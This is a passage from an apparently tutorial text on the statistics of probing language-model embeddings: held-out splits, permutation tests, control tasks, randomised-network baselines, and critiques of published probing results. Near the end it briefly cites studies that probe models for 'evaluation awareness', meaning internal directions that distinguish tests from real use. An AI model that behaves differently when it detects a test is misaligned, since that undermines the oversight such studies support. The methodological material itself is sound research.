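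Finally, they looked for evidence that the model uses this information. They found individual neurons with weights similar to the probe directions, and changing the activation of one of these neurons altered the decade the model predicted for a song, a film and a book. Others have since re-analysed the data with randomised networks as a control.

The animal researcher could hold out groups in the same way, for example by training on mammals and testing on birds and insects. But her list has nine mammals and one ant, so she would have only one animal to test on.

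### Probes that fail on new inputs and new corpora

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) gives an idea of how often a good training fit fails to carry over to held-out data. It studies function vectors, which are directions that, when added to a language model's embeddings, make the model perform a task such as naming a country's capital. To see whether the answers were already present in the embeddings, Nadaf trained probes for 12 tasks at every second layer of six models. Each task had between 60 and 95 inputs, written in eight prompt templates. Nadaf split the data by input, so no test input appeared in the training data in any template.

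A probe's score was the share of inputs for which the right answer was among its ten highest-ranked tokens. On the training inputs, 591 probes scored at least 95 per cent. Of these, 165 generalised, scoring at least 50 per cent on new inputs, while the other 426 fell below 10 per cent.

These probes were small neural networks with 1,024 hidden units, which can memorise more easily than linear probes. But no task had more than about 610 training examples, so a linear probe in 4,096 dimensions could also have fitted the training data perfectly. Some of the failures probably come from the test's design. Almost every country has a different capital, so the right answer for a new country had usually not appeared in training, and the probe could not have learned it. The test sets were also small, with fewer than 20 different inputs per task.

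Even a probe that works on new inputs from the same source may fail on inputs from another. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) trained five kinds of probe, linear and non-linear, to predict language learners' proficiency from embeddings of their essays. They used seven models to embed 6,049 essays in seven languages from nine corpora. They scored the probes with a form of kappa that penalises large errors more than small ones, where 1 means perfect agreement with the human ratings and 0 means chance agreement.

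| | Random 20% held out | Whole corpus withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all probes | 0.587 | 0.379 |
| Baseline with three surface features | 0.446 | 0.336 |

The baseline used only essay length, average sentence length and average word length. With a random split, the probes beat it by 0.141. On held-out corpora, the advantage shrank to 0.043.

Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan suggest that the probes had learned to recognise the corpora, which differ in their languages, topics, rating methods and mix of levels. In the Italian corpus, 775 of the 806 essays are at the second or third lowest level, so a probe that recognises Italian can make a good guess at the level without measuring the quality of the writing. This improves scores on a random split because every corpus appears in both the training and test data. Part of the drop may also come from how kappa works, since it tends to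 be lower when the essays in a corpus differ little in level. That would help to explain why the surface baseline also lost 0.11.

The linear regression probes did unusually badly on one of the larger models, which has 4,096 numbers per embedding. With a random split, they scored 0.531 on average, compared with 0.630 on a smaller model of the same family with 2,560 numbers per embedding. The training set had about 4,840 essays, only slightly more than the 4,096 numbers in each embedding, so double descent may account for some of the difference.

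Mishra and colleagues separated several kinds of change in test data that usually occur together. Their probes lost about 0.03 in AUROC on medical specialties that were absent from the training data, and about 0.10 on questions rewritten in another style. On two other collections of exam questions, they lost 0.12 and 0.21. The format of the questions did not explain the larger loss. The comparison may slightly overstate the last two losses because it used the layer that scored best on the original test questions.

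## Shuffled targets and randomised networks as controls

To judge a held-out score, the researcher needs to know what score to expect when there is nothing to find. The way she divides the data can push that score below an R² of 0 or an accuracy of 50 per cent. She can measure this baseline for her own analysis by breaking the link she is looking for and running everything again. She can shuffle the sizes, which breaks their link to the embeddings, or randomise the network's weights, which removes whatever the network learned in training.

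### The permutation test

To run a permutation test, the researcher

1. carries out her whole analysis with the real sizes and records the score;
2. shuffles the sizes among the animals and leaves the embeddings as they are;
3. repeats the whole analysis with the shuffled sizes and records the new score;
4. repeats steps 2 and 3 until she has B shuffled scores;
5. counts the shuffled scores that are at least as high as the real one, calls this number b, and computes

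p = (1 + b)/(B + 1)

If 12 of 999 shuffled runs do at least as well as the real one, p is 13/1,000, or 0.013.

The formula adds 1 to both counts because the real order of sizes is one of the possible orders. If size has no connection with the embeddings, the real run is one of B + 1 interchangeable runs, and its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. The chance of a p of 0.05 or less is then at most 5 per cent. Unlike the F-test, this needs no Gaussian assumption. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for such tests throughout interpretability research and points out that they are valid for any number of shuffles. The smallest possible p is 1/(B + 1), which is 0.048 for 20 shuffles and 0.0099 for 100.

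Step 3 must include every choice the researcher made. If she tries 32 layers, reports the best, and then shuffles the sizes on that layer only, she is comparing the best of 32 real scores with shuffled scores from a single layer, and p will tend to be too small. She should search all 32 layers again after each shuffle and compare the best real score with the best score from each shuffle.

Any bias in how she splits the data also affects the shuffled runs. In simulations by Austin and colleagues, logistic regression under leave-one-out cross-validation averaged an AUROC of 0.23 on random data. An AUROC of 0.5 on real data under the same procedure looks like guessing but could be well above chance.

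### Why the score must come from held-out data

Suppose the researcher uses the training R² of a least-squares probe as her score. Her ten embeddings are in general position and n is no greater than d + 1, so the probe fits every order of the sizes perfectly. Every shuffled run ties with the real one, b equals B, and

p = (1 + B)/(B + 1) = 1

This is the correct result for a score that is the same for every order. In practice she may not see it, because rounding errors make the computed training R² vary slightly, with values such as 0.9999999999999996 and 0.9999999999999998. Software that compares these values exactly can then return almost any p, including a small one. Rounding the scores to a few decimal places restores the ties.

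A ridge penalty lowers the training R², but if the embeddings form a regular simplex, every order still gives the same value. Leave-one-out scores also tie on an exact simplex, at −0.23 for every order, so p is again 1. A permutation test can detect structure only if some animals are closer together than others, or if the researcher has far more animals.

### How the number of points limits p

Four animals of different sizes have 4! = 24 possible orders. About one shuffle in 24 will reproduce the real order, so p can't fall much below 1/24, or 0.042, however many times the researcher shuffles. With so few orders, it is simpler to score all of them and take p as the share that score at least as high as the real one, counting the real one.

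If the four sizes are evenly spaced, the smallest possible p doubles from 1/24 to 2/24, or 0.083. Reversing the scores 1, 2, 3 and 4 replaces each score y with 5 − y. A linear probe with a constant then reverses its predictions in the same way, so the squared errors and the held-out R² stay the same, and the real order always ties with its reverse. Four evenly spaced sizes therefore cannot reach the 5 per cent level, even if the probe predicts every held-out animal exactly. With yes-or-no labels, swapping all the labels likewise leaves accuracy unchanged.

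| Targets | Possible arrangements | Smallest p | Smallest p if the mirror image ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 distinct values | 24 | 0.042 | 0.083 |
| 5 distinct values | 120 | 0.008 | 0.017 |
| 6 labels, 3 yes and 3 no | 20 | 0.050 | 0.100 |
| 10 labels, 5 yes and 5 no | 252 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| 10 distinct values | 3,628,800 | 0.0000003 | 0.0000006 |

Ten balanced labels are enough for a single test, but not for a search across many layers. If the researcher tests 32 layers separately and divides the 5 per cent level by 32 to allow for this, she needs a p-value of 0.0016 or less. With only 252 possible arrangements of the labels, the p-value cannot fall below 1/252, or about 0.004.

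In the earlier example of four animals in two similar pairs (ant with mouse, elephant with whale), the Bayesian evidence for the real scores was 55 times that for a shuffled order. But a permutation test can't give a p-value below 1/3 here, because two of the six possible arrangements of the scores give both animals in each pair the same score.

Ten animals with distinct sizes can be shuffled into more than enough orders to give fine-grained p-values, but that doesn't make the test sensitive. With evenly spread embeddings in 4,096 dimensions, a true size direction raises the expected held-out R² by only about 0.2 per cent, far less than R² varies between shuffles. A high p-value from ten animals is therefore not evidence that the network fails to represent size.

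### Control tasks and selectivity

The researcher also has to decide which labels to move together. Suppose she embeds each of her ten animals in 20 different sentences, which gives 200 embeddings, and holds out a random fifth of the sentences. A probe can do well by identifying the animal and returning the size it had in the training sentences, even if the network encodes nothing about size. If she shuffles the 200 labels individually, the same animal has different sizes in different sentences, so identifying it no longer helps. The shuffled scores will be low and the real score will look highly significant. She should instead shuffle the sizes among the ten animals, so that all 20 sentences about an animal still share a label.

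The control tasks in Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) work in much the same way. They studied probes that predict parts of speech from the embeddings of ELMo, a language model, using a standard collection of English text with 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn in proportion to the tags' real frequencies, and used it wherever the word occurred. These random tags are unrelated to the words' grammar, so a probe can predict them only by memorising each word's tag. Its score can be no higher than the share of words in the test text that also occur in the training text, plus lucky guesses on the rest.

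They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, weight matrix limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Neural, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All these figures are accuracies on held-out text. The linear probe still got 71.2 per cent of the random tags right, because the test text mostly reuses words from the training text. Holding out sentences therefore does not stop a probe from memorising words. The larger neural probe was only 0.1 points better than the linear one on the real task but 21.6 points better at memorising random tags, so Hewitt and Liang suggest that its small advantage on the real task may come from the probe rather than from ELMo.

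Their second task was to find the word that each word in a sentence depends on grammatically. The control task randomly assigned each vocabulary word to point to itself, the first word of the sentence or the last. A neural probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3 per cent on the real task and 93.0 per cent on the control, a selectivity of −0.7.

Dropout, the most common way of restraining probes in such studies, switches off random parts of the probe's input and hidden layers during training. It did not reliably raise selectivity. Shrinking the hidden layer, penalising large weights and training on fewer sentences worked better, although the right settings were hard to guess in advance. Training on fewer sentences helped with parts of speech because the probe needed fewer examples to learn the real tags than the random ones. For grammatical dependencies, it considerably lowered accuracy on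 the real task.

Selectivity also reversed the ranking of the layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). A word's identity seems easier to read from the first layer, which would help a probe predict both the real tags and the random ones.

Selectivity, the difference between the two accuracies, does not measure how much of the real score came from the network. The neural probe's selectivity of 4.5 shows that it could have memorised most of what it needed, but it may not have done so. Selectivity is more useful for choosing between probes with similar accuracy on the real task.

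### A dispute over concept geometry in Gemma

An argument about Gemma-2B, a small open language model from Google, depended on what a shuffle should keep fixed. To predict the next token, a language model compares its final embedding with a vector for each token in its vocabulary, called the token's unembedding. In Gemma-2B, each unembedding has 2,048 numbers. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) asked how unembeddings reflect categories such as animal, mammal and bird.

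They took the categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy, and kept 593 noun and 364 verb categories with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. They whitened the unembeddings, rescaling them so that every direction has variance 1 over the whole vocabulary. Then they estimated a vector for each category on which the category's words have large and nearly equal projections.

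Park and colleagues originally described the result as "a remarkably simple structure". Categories such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish formed simplices, and each step down the hierarchy added a component perpendicular to the parent category's vector. For example, if u is the vector for animal and c is the vector for mammal, then c − u is perpendicular to u. They derived this from the idea that moving an embedding along the animal vector should make animal words more likely without favouring mammals over birds.

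*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, an online critique, tested five made-up categories of about 100 unrelated words each. One included "toaster", "penguin", "jelly" and "cactus". With the original code, the made-up categories also formed simplices and right angles. So did the real animal categories when random numbers replaced Gemma's unembeddings.

The simplices were to be expected, since a few points in thousands of dimensions nearly always form one. The right angles follow from whitening and from the way the categories nest. Whitening pushes the word vectors towards right angles with each other. Suppose that it succeeds completely and that every word vector has length 1. Let the parent category have m words, k of which also belong to the child, and let each category's vector be the average of its words, which Park and colleagues say is similar to their own estimate.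 The child and parent averages share k words, with weights 1/k and 1/m, so

c·u = k × (1/k) × (1/m) = 1/m

u·u = m × (1/m) × (1/m) = 1/m

and (c − u)·u = 0. The right angle is exact whichever words the child contains. It would be the same if the child were "dog, sandwich, running" and the parent added "France, scientist, diamond". Gemma has about 256,000 tokens and only 2,048 dimensions, so whitening can't make all the words exactly perpendicular, but random vectors in that many dimensions are nearly so. Their cosine similarity is typically about 1/√2,048, or 0.02.

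Park agreed in an online reply that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines, and pointed to a second version of the paper that added several. He rejected one objection, which concerned joy and sadness. The critics had plotted words for joy against the vector for sadness, found them near zero, and argued that opposites should not be perpendicular. Park estimated vectors for both emotions from the critics' word lists and found a cosine of 0.68 between the sadness vector and the difference of the two vectors, so this pair did not show the right angle found in the hierarchy.

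### What the new baselines show

The first baseline replaces the true parent with a randomly chosen category. If c is the child's vector and u is the random category's, the cosine between c − u and u is far from zero. Park and colleagues take this as a sign that the right angles found with true parents are more than an effect of high dimension. Lee and colleagues object that this contrast is largely trivial. If c and u are unrelated, c·u is about 0, so (c − u)·u is about −‖u‖². The cosine is then about −1/√2, or −0.71, for any two unrelated vectors of equal length, so the baseline mainly shows that a random category doesn't contain the child's words.

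The second baseline shuffles the unembeddings among the words, so that "mammal" gets a random subset of the random vectors assigned to "animal". The right angles remained after this shuffle, as the calculation above predicts. To remove the effect of shared words, Park and colleagues then estimated each category's vector from a separate random 70 per cent of its words. With these estimates, the cosines stayed near zero for the real unembeddings but fell to about −0.2 for the shuffled ones.

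The same model explains the −0.2. The parent's sample now has 0.7m words, so u·u rises to 1/(0.7m). The child's sample has 0.7k words, of which only 70 per cent are in the parent's sample, so c·u is still 1/m and (c − u)·u is about −0.43/m. The cosine is then −0.24 if the parent has twice as many words as the child, and −0.19 if it has three times as many. With random word vectors, the averages depend heavily on which words are sampled. Real categories avoid this because their words have something in common, which shows up in any large enough sample. The split therefore supports the claim that the words of a category share a component. It is much weaker evidence for the right angle, since unrelated vectors in 2,048 dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway.

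A more direct test of the shared component is whether a category's vector works on words that were not used to estimate it. Park and colleagues estimated each vector from 70 per cent of the category's words and projected the other 30 per cent onto it, on a scale where 1 means full membership. For most categories, the held-out words scored near 1 and random words near 0. When they shuffled the unembeddings, the held-out words also scored near 0. This is good evidence that Gemma's unembeddings have a direction for most categories.

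The result may still be somewhat too good, because the word lists include plurals and capitalised forms. A random split can put "dog" among the training words and "Dogs" among the test words, and the two probably have similar unembeddings. Shuffling the vectors one by one breaks this similarity too, so the baseline can't reveal the problem. As with the animals in 20 sentences, keeping all forms of a word together when splitting and shuffling would be fairer.

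Park and colleagues also report that adding the difference between the animal and plant vectors to an embedding raised the model's log-odds for animal words over plant words by 5.1 on average. The log-odds for reptiles over mammals changed by only −0.06. These figures are weak evidence that the effect extends to new words, because Park and colleagues estimated the vectors from the full word lists and then measured the effect on the same words. The change in log-odds is the projection of the words on the vector, and the fitting method makes that projection large for any list.

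Their comparison of sibling categories is stronger. The vectors for mammal and bird are similar in the real unembeddings but nearly perpendicular in the shuffled ones, even though neither category contains the other's words. A later study, *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026), supports this part of the claim. It predicts that, for small family trees of 15 words from WordNet, the direction in which the word vectors vary most should mainly separate levels of the tree. The next direction should separate the largest branches, such as plants from animals, and later ones should separate finer branches, such as birds from fish.

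They scored the prediction by the overlap between the k leading directions of the theory and those of the data. For random directions among 15 words, the expected overlap is k/15, by the same reasoning that gives the average R² from chance. Gemma's unembeddings scored well above both this level and a baseline with shuffled pairings of words and vectors. The agreement held for trees from many parts of WordNet, with and without whitening.

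Nava and Wyart derived their prediction from the fact that words close together in WordNet tend to appear near each other more often in text. When they built artificial embeddings from this rule alone, the cosine between c − u and u was close to zero, as in Gemma. The near-right angles can therefore arise without a mechanism specific to hierarchies, so they don't show that the model keeps the categories apart for the functional reasons that Park and colleagues gave.

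The right angles also failed to appear when Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, applied the same estimator to mathematical concepts such as groups and rings, using other language models' embeddings of texts about them. Unlike the WordNet categories, these concepts are defined by texts rather than lists of words, and their names take several tokens.

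For Gemma, the evidence still supports the claims that most WordNet categories have a direction that works on held-out words and that categories close together in WordNet have similar vectors. The simplices are uninformative, and the revised abstract uses the more general term "polytopes". The right angles do appear under whitening, but Park and colleagues did not find them without it, and they are weak evidence about how the model organises its concepts.

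### What shuffled targets cannot detect

A permutation test checks whether the embeddings are related to the targets at all. For most properties of language, they would be related even without any computation by the network, because both the property and the embeddings depend on the words of the text. The test therefore can't distinguish a property that the network computes from one that the probe could have predicted from the input alone.

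Gangloff's concept vectors, for example, separated texts about one mathematical concept from texts about others with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.79 in most layers, while shuffled labels would give about 0.5. But word statistics from the same texts reached 0.98. The vectors would easily pass a permutation test, and that still would not show that they capture anything beyond vocabulary.

Random weights don't necessarily destroy this information. Suppose a researcher represents a film review by the average of its tokens' random input embeddings. Projecting this average onto a direction w gives the average of w·e over the review, where e is a token's embedding. Training the probe can find a w for which w·e is positive for "excellent" and negative for "awful", so the probe can predict whether a new review is favourable. The network contributes only a different random vector for each word. Random layers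 on top distort these vectors but usually leave much of the information intact.

A permutation test also can't show which direction is right. When there are fewer training points than embedding dimensions, infinitely many directions fit the training data, and several may do equally well on held-out points. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats this kind of ambiguity as a more basic problem than sampling error, because better error bars do not remove it.

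### Randomised networks as a control

To find out what training contributed, the researcher can run the same probe on a network with the same architecture but random weights. She keeps the texts, targets and split the same, and repeats this for B different sets of random weights. She then applies the formula for p, with b as the number of randomised networks that score at least as high as the trained one. She again needs a held-out score, because with ten animals the randomised networks would tie with the trained one on the training R².

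How much of the network she randomises determines what the comparison can show:

| What she randomises | What she keeps | What a higher real score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The targets, one by one | The trained network | The embeddings are connected with the targets |
| The targets, word by word | The network and the repetition of words | The probe does more than recognise words |
| All the network's weights | The architecture and the texts | Training made the property easier to decode |
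| The layers above the input | The trained input embeddings | The trained layers do more than random ones would |

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also lists partially trained networks and random rotations of the embeddings as possible controls. Rotation takes little compute, but it is useless as a control for a linear probe fitted by least squares or ridge regression. Rotating all the embeddings rotates the fitted weights with them and leaves every prediction unchanged, so the control always scores the same as the real run. Rotation can only help with methods that depend on individual coordinates, such as a search for single neurons.

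### The dead-salmon experiments

The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. In a standard analysis, parts of its brain seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The researchers had tested very many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

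*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reproduces the effect with the language model BERT after replacing all its weights with random numbers. The input was 300 sentences from film reviews. Many principal components of the embeddings correlated with whether a review was favourable at the uncorrected 5 per cent level, though correcting for the number of tests would remove this result. Linear probes on the same embeddings also predicted the sentiment of held-out sentences better than chance. That result would survive the correction, because the probes could use information about sentiment in the words themselves.

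Three further experiments compare each trained network with 100 randomised ones, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.0099. The first used 1,000 review sentences and ten-fold cross-validation. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT clearly beat random guessing, but none significantly outperformed probes on the randomised networks. The later layers came closer to significance.

The experiment shows that beating random guessing on this dataset isn't evidence of anything BERT learned. It doesn't prove that BERT fails to represent sentiment. Each probe was trained on 900 sentences in 768 dimensions, where a linear classifier can almost certainly separate any labels. Sampling noise may have hidden a real advantage of the trained network, and a larger set of labelled sentences might have revealed it.

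The second experiment predicted parts of speech in 500 sentences. Here the middle layers of the trained BERT did beat the randomised networks, but by much less than they beat the baseline of always guessing the most common tag. The other layers did not clearly beat the randomised networks. They still contain information about parts of speech, since much of it comes from each word's identity and survives a pass through random layers, but the comparison measures only what training added.

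The third experiment returned to Gurnee and Tegmark's places around the world. It used a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, the smallest kind they had considered, and averaged the embeddings of each name's tokens. The randomised versions kept Pythia's trained input embeddings and replaced only the layers above them.

A ridge probe on the raw input embeddings already reached a held-out R² of about 0.45. Parts of a place name often hint at where the place is. For instance, "San" is common in Spanish-speaking countries, and "-ville" in French- and English-speaking ones. Passing the embeddings through random layers lowered R² to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained model's last layers scored higher than the random ones by about 25 times the standard deviation of the randomised scores.

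A difference of 25 standard deviations is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is not necessarily large. The randomised scores varied little, so even a small improvement would be many standard deviations above their average, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes the improvement as slight. Random layers also damage the information in the input, so a trained layer could score above 0.38 just by preserving it. To show that the trained layers add geographical information that a linear probe can read, the researcher should compare their score with the raw embeddings' 0.45.

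The largest Llama 2 model reached 0.911 on the same dataset, although with the last token's embedding instead of an average. A result for a model with 160 million parameters can't show how much of that score came from the names themselves. To find out, researchers would have to run the same controls on the larger model.

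## Baselines with fewer parameters

Besides testing her probe with held-out data and shuffled scores, the researcher can replace it with one that has too few adjustable numbers to fit every possible set of ten scores. Such a probe can fail on the training data, so a close fit is some evidence that the embeddings are connected with size. When she counts the adjustable numbers, she has to include every choice she made after looking at the scores.

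### A few principal components

The ten centred embeddings vary along nine principal components. Instead of 4,096 weights, the researcher can fit one weight for each of the first k components, plus a constant:

ŷ = b + c₁z₁ + … + c_k z_k

Here z₁ is an animal's position along the first component, z₂ its position along the second, and so on. The components depend only on the embeddings, so shuffling the sizes doesn't change them. The fit adjusts k + 1 numbers to the scores and leaves 9 − k residual degrees of freedom. With two components, there are seven, and an R² above 0.58 would be significant at the 5 per cent level. She must choose k before she sees the scores.

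Marks and Tegmark plotted true and false statements on the first two components of Llama 2's embeddings, and the two groups separated visibly in the larger models. The components were found without labels, so the separation could not come from overfitting. But the statements followed a fixed template, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", so that little apart from truth varied. When they used the embedding of each statement's last word instead of its full stop, the leading components sometimes grouped the statements by that word, with one cluster for statements ending in "China".

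Ten animal names differ in many ways besides size, and the first principal component may reflect any of them. A regression on the first few components misses size if size lies along a direction with little variance. If the ten embeddings form a regular simplex, all nine components have the same variance and their order is arbitrary. Regressing size on the first k components then gives an average R² of k/9, even if the network represents size perfectly.

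### An axis fixed in advance

A researcher can avoid fitting a direction by computing it from other words. Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, did this with GloVe, a set of word embeddings computed from how often words occur near each other. For size, they subtracted the vectors for "small", "little" and "tiny" from each of those for "large", "big" and "huge", and averaged the nine differences. They then projected the vectors for the names of animals and other things onto this direction and compared the results with people's ratings.

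With the axis fixed, the researcher fits only a slope and a constant to her ten animals, which leaves eight residual degrees of freedom. An R² of 0.40 would then be significant. The axis also fixes which end is large, so she can count a negative correlation as a failure, which lowers the threshold to 0.30. She can rank any ten points in general position perfectly by fitting the direction, but a perfect ranking on a fixed axis would be strong evidence, because an axis unrelated to size would produce one only once in 3,628,800 times.

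Grand and colleagues tested 52 combinations of a category and a property, most with 50 items. The median correlation with the ratings was 0.47, and 32 of the 52 passed permutation tests after correction for multiple comparisons. Correlations ranged from −0.15 for cities by cost to 0.94 for first names by gender. Using only one end of an axis, such as the average of the embeddings for "large", "big" and "huge", lowered the median correlation to 0.06, presumably because those embeddings also encode much besides size.

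A correlation of 0.47 is too weak to detect reliably with ten animals. The researcher would need about 33 for an 80 per cent chance of a significant result at the 5 per cent level.

The method can also miss a property that the network represents, if the adjectives give the wrong direction. The nine differences behind each axis were only loosely aligned. In an earlier version of the study, *Semantic projection* (Grand, Blank and colleagues, 2018), the average cosine between one difference and the mean of the other eight was 0.53, an angle of 57 degrees. A researcher who tries several pairs of adjectives and keeps the best one is still fitting the direction.

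An axis can also come from whole prompts. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses 16 pairs of prompts to build an axis for whether a model is facing a test. Both prompts in a pair set the same task, but one mentions a benchmark or test and the other reads like a request from a user. None of the pairs comes from the four datasets used to test the axis, so it cannot have been fitted to their labels.

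### Difference of means and reversed regression

For yes-or-no labels, a popular direction is the difference between the average embeddings of the two classes,

w = μ₊ − μ₋

Marks and Tegmark call a probe with this direction a mass-mean probe. Its w consists of 4,096 numbers that all depend on the labels, so it doesn't have few parameters, even though it needs no optimisation. Ridge regression approaches the same direction as the penalty grows without limit, and even that much penalty doesn't make the training fit informative.

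Suppose the researcher randomly labels five of ten isotropic embeddings "small" and the other five "large". The centred projections on w are then about +819 for one class and −819 for the other, with a scatter of only about 40. If the embeddings formed an exact simplex, each class would project to a single value, and w would be the maximal data piling direction. The fit leaves no residual degrees of freedom, so she can judge this direction only on held-out animals.

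The difference of means has an advantage over more flexible probes. If the statements also vary along a second direction that is not perpendicular to truth, logistic regression tilts away from the truth direction to reduce the interference, whereas the difference of means does not. Marks and Tegmark fitted both directions to statements about cities, then added each one to a model's internal states while it classified false statements about Spanish words. In the Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters, the difference of means moved the answers 77 per cent of the way to those for true statements, and the logistic regression direction moved them only 13 per cent. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the figures were 58 and 55 per cent.

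This success doesn't prove that w is a truth direction. In the smaller model, the difference of means between texts with likely and unlikely last words still moved the answers 70 per cent of the way, though the texts were neither true nor false. A difference of means picks up everything that differs on average between the classes. It misses any property that leaves the averages equal, such as when one class lies in the middle and the other on both sides.

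To make the training fit informative, the researcher can reverse the regression and predict the embedding from the size:

xⱼ = aⱼ + bⱼ y + error  for j = 1, …, 4,096

Reversed regression predicts each coordinate xⱼ from size, with a separate slope and constant fitted to ten animals, so each regression has eight residual degrees of freedom. When the sizes are labeled +1 and −1, with five animals in each class, the vector of slopes (b₁, …, b₄₀₉₆) is exactly half the difference of the class means. Reversed regression and the difference of means therefore find the same direction, but reversed regression also measures how much of the embeddings' variance the sizes explain, and ten sizes cannot explain all the variance of ten points in 4,096 dimensions.

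When the sizes are randomly shuffled, the fit explains on average 1/9 (0.11) of the total variance, regardless of the embeddings. For any order of the sizes, the explained share can't exceed the first principal component's share. The researcher can run a permutation test on the explained share without holding out any animals, because different orders usually give different values, though on an exact simplex every order gives 1/9. Multiplying eight by 4,096 to claim 32,768 degrees of freedom would be wrong, because the coordinates are correlated and she still has only ten animals.

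Reversed regression misses properties that account for little of the embeddings' variance, even if a probe with enough data could decode them perfectly. If size were one of 4,096 equally strong directions, the share of variance it explains would rise on average from 0.1111 to 0.1113, which is less than the chance variation of about 0.002.

### Search as a hidden parameter

A fit with one slope is only as simple as the way the researcher chose what to fit it to. Suppose she computes the correlation between size and each of the 4,096 numbers in the embedding, and reports the strongest. If all of them are independent Gaussian noise, this is what she will typically find with ten animals:

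| Numbers searched | Median of the strongest correlation, ignoring sign | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| 4,096 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| 131,072 (32 layers) | 0.97 | 0.93 |

A fit to the best of the 4,096 axes has one slope and one constant, so it appears to have eight residual degrees of freedom. An F-test that ignores the search would give it a p-value of about 0.0002. Multiplying by the 4,096 candidates gives 0.7, which is no evidence. To reach the 5 per cent level after this correction, she would need a correlation of about 0.96. Least squares extends the search from the 4,096 axes to every direction and always finds a correlation of 1.

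Probing studies often use searches of this kind. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) looked for a direction in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct that separates test prompts from real use. They computed one difference of means for each of six training datasets at each of 80 layers, which gave 480 directions. For each dataset, they kept the layer with the highest AUROC on one benchmark and reported AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.83 on that same benchmark. The highest-scoring direction came from training data built from the benchmark.

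The direction chosen for further work scored 0.816, compared with 0.517 for random directions at the same layer. A fairer control would also have scored each random direction at its best of 80 layers. The gap is probably too large for the search over layers to explain, and the chosen direction also worked on several other datasets.

### Freedman's screening experiment

The statistician David Freedman showed in 1983 how searching for predictors makes standard tests misleading. According to Lukacs and colleagues, he generated tables of random numbers with 100 rows and 51 columns, using one column as the target and the other 50 as predictors. He fitted a regression to all 50 predictors, then fitted a second using only those significant at the lenient 25 per cent level. Alexej (2017), in *Freedman's paradox*, attributes the danger to feeding the results of one procedure into another on the same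 data.

The first regression's R² averages 50/99, or 0.51, but its F is about 1, so the test correctly finds no relationship. About 12 or 13 predictors pass the screen. If the predictors are treated as uncorrelated, the second regression has an R² of about 0.37 and an F of about 4, with a p-value below 0.001. Four or five of its predictors look significant at the 5 per cent level, where less than one would be expected by chance. The second test assumes that someone picked these predictors before seeing the target, but they were the best-performing quarter of the original 50.

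Lukacs and colleagues ran a smaller version with 40 rows and 20 predictors, using stepwise selection, which adds and removes predictors according to their p-values. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for the selected predictors contained the true value of zero only 42 per cent of the time. Selection also exaggerates real effects. When one predictor had a true weight of 0.05, its average estimate in the models that included it was 0.168, because it was usually selected only when chance had inflated its estimate.

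Correcting for the number of candidates isn't always enough. *Honest confidence intervals for the error variance in stepwise regression* gives an example with monthly returns of McDonald's shares and more candidate predictors than months. Stepwise selection kept 17 predictors and reached an R² of 0.91. Six had p-values below 0.0001, well under the corrected threshold of 0.001. After so much selection, the remaining errors underestimate the noise, which makes every p-value too low.

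The animal researcher would face the same problem if she picked the three coordinates that correlate best with size and refitted her probe to them. On pure noise, the best coordinate alone typically has an R² of 0.84, while the F-test for three weights requires only 0.70.

### Baselines that never see the network

A probe can pass all these tests and still detect something trivial. In the researcher's list, larger animals tend to have longer names. The number of letters in the name has a correlation of 0.54 with size, so a linear fit with a single slope gives an R² of 0.29. A direction in the network that encoded only name length would give the same R².

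She can check for this by predicting size from properties of the input alone, such as word length or word frequency. For longer texts, a common baseline is a bag-of-words classifier, which uses word counts and ignores word order. These baselines don't use the network, so they show whether the property could already be predicted from the input. They don't necessarily have few parameters, since a bag-of-words classifier has one weight for each word in its vocabulary.

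In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for requests to AI assistants. They trained probes on 1,600 requests to predict three yes-or-no properties: whether the request needs outside information, whether it needs processing such as arithmetic, and whether it changes something, as a booking does. The table gives the percentage of new requests for which each method got all three properties right. Guessing would get 12.5 per cent.

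| Method | 920 ordinary requests | 220 requests with misleading wording |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words and word pairs | 83.3 | 38.6 |
| The same plus short letter sequences | 86.0 | 35.9 |
| Separate sentence-embedding model | 84.1 | 37.3 |
| Probes on four language models | 92.5 to 94.8 | 58.2 to 62.3 |

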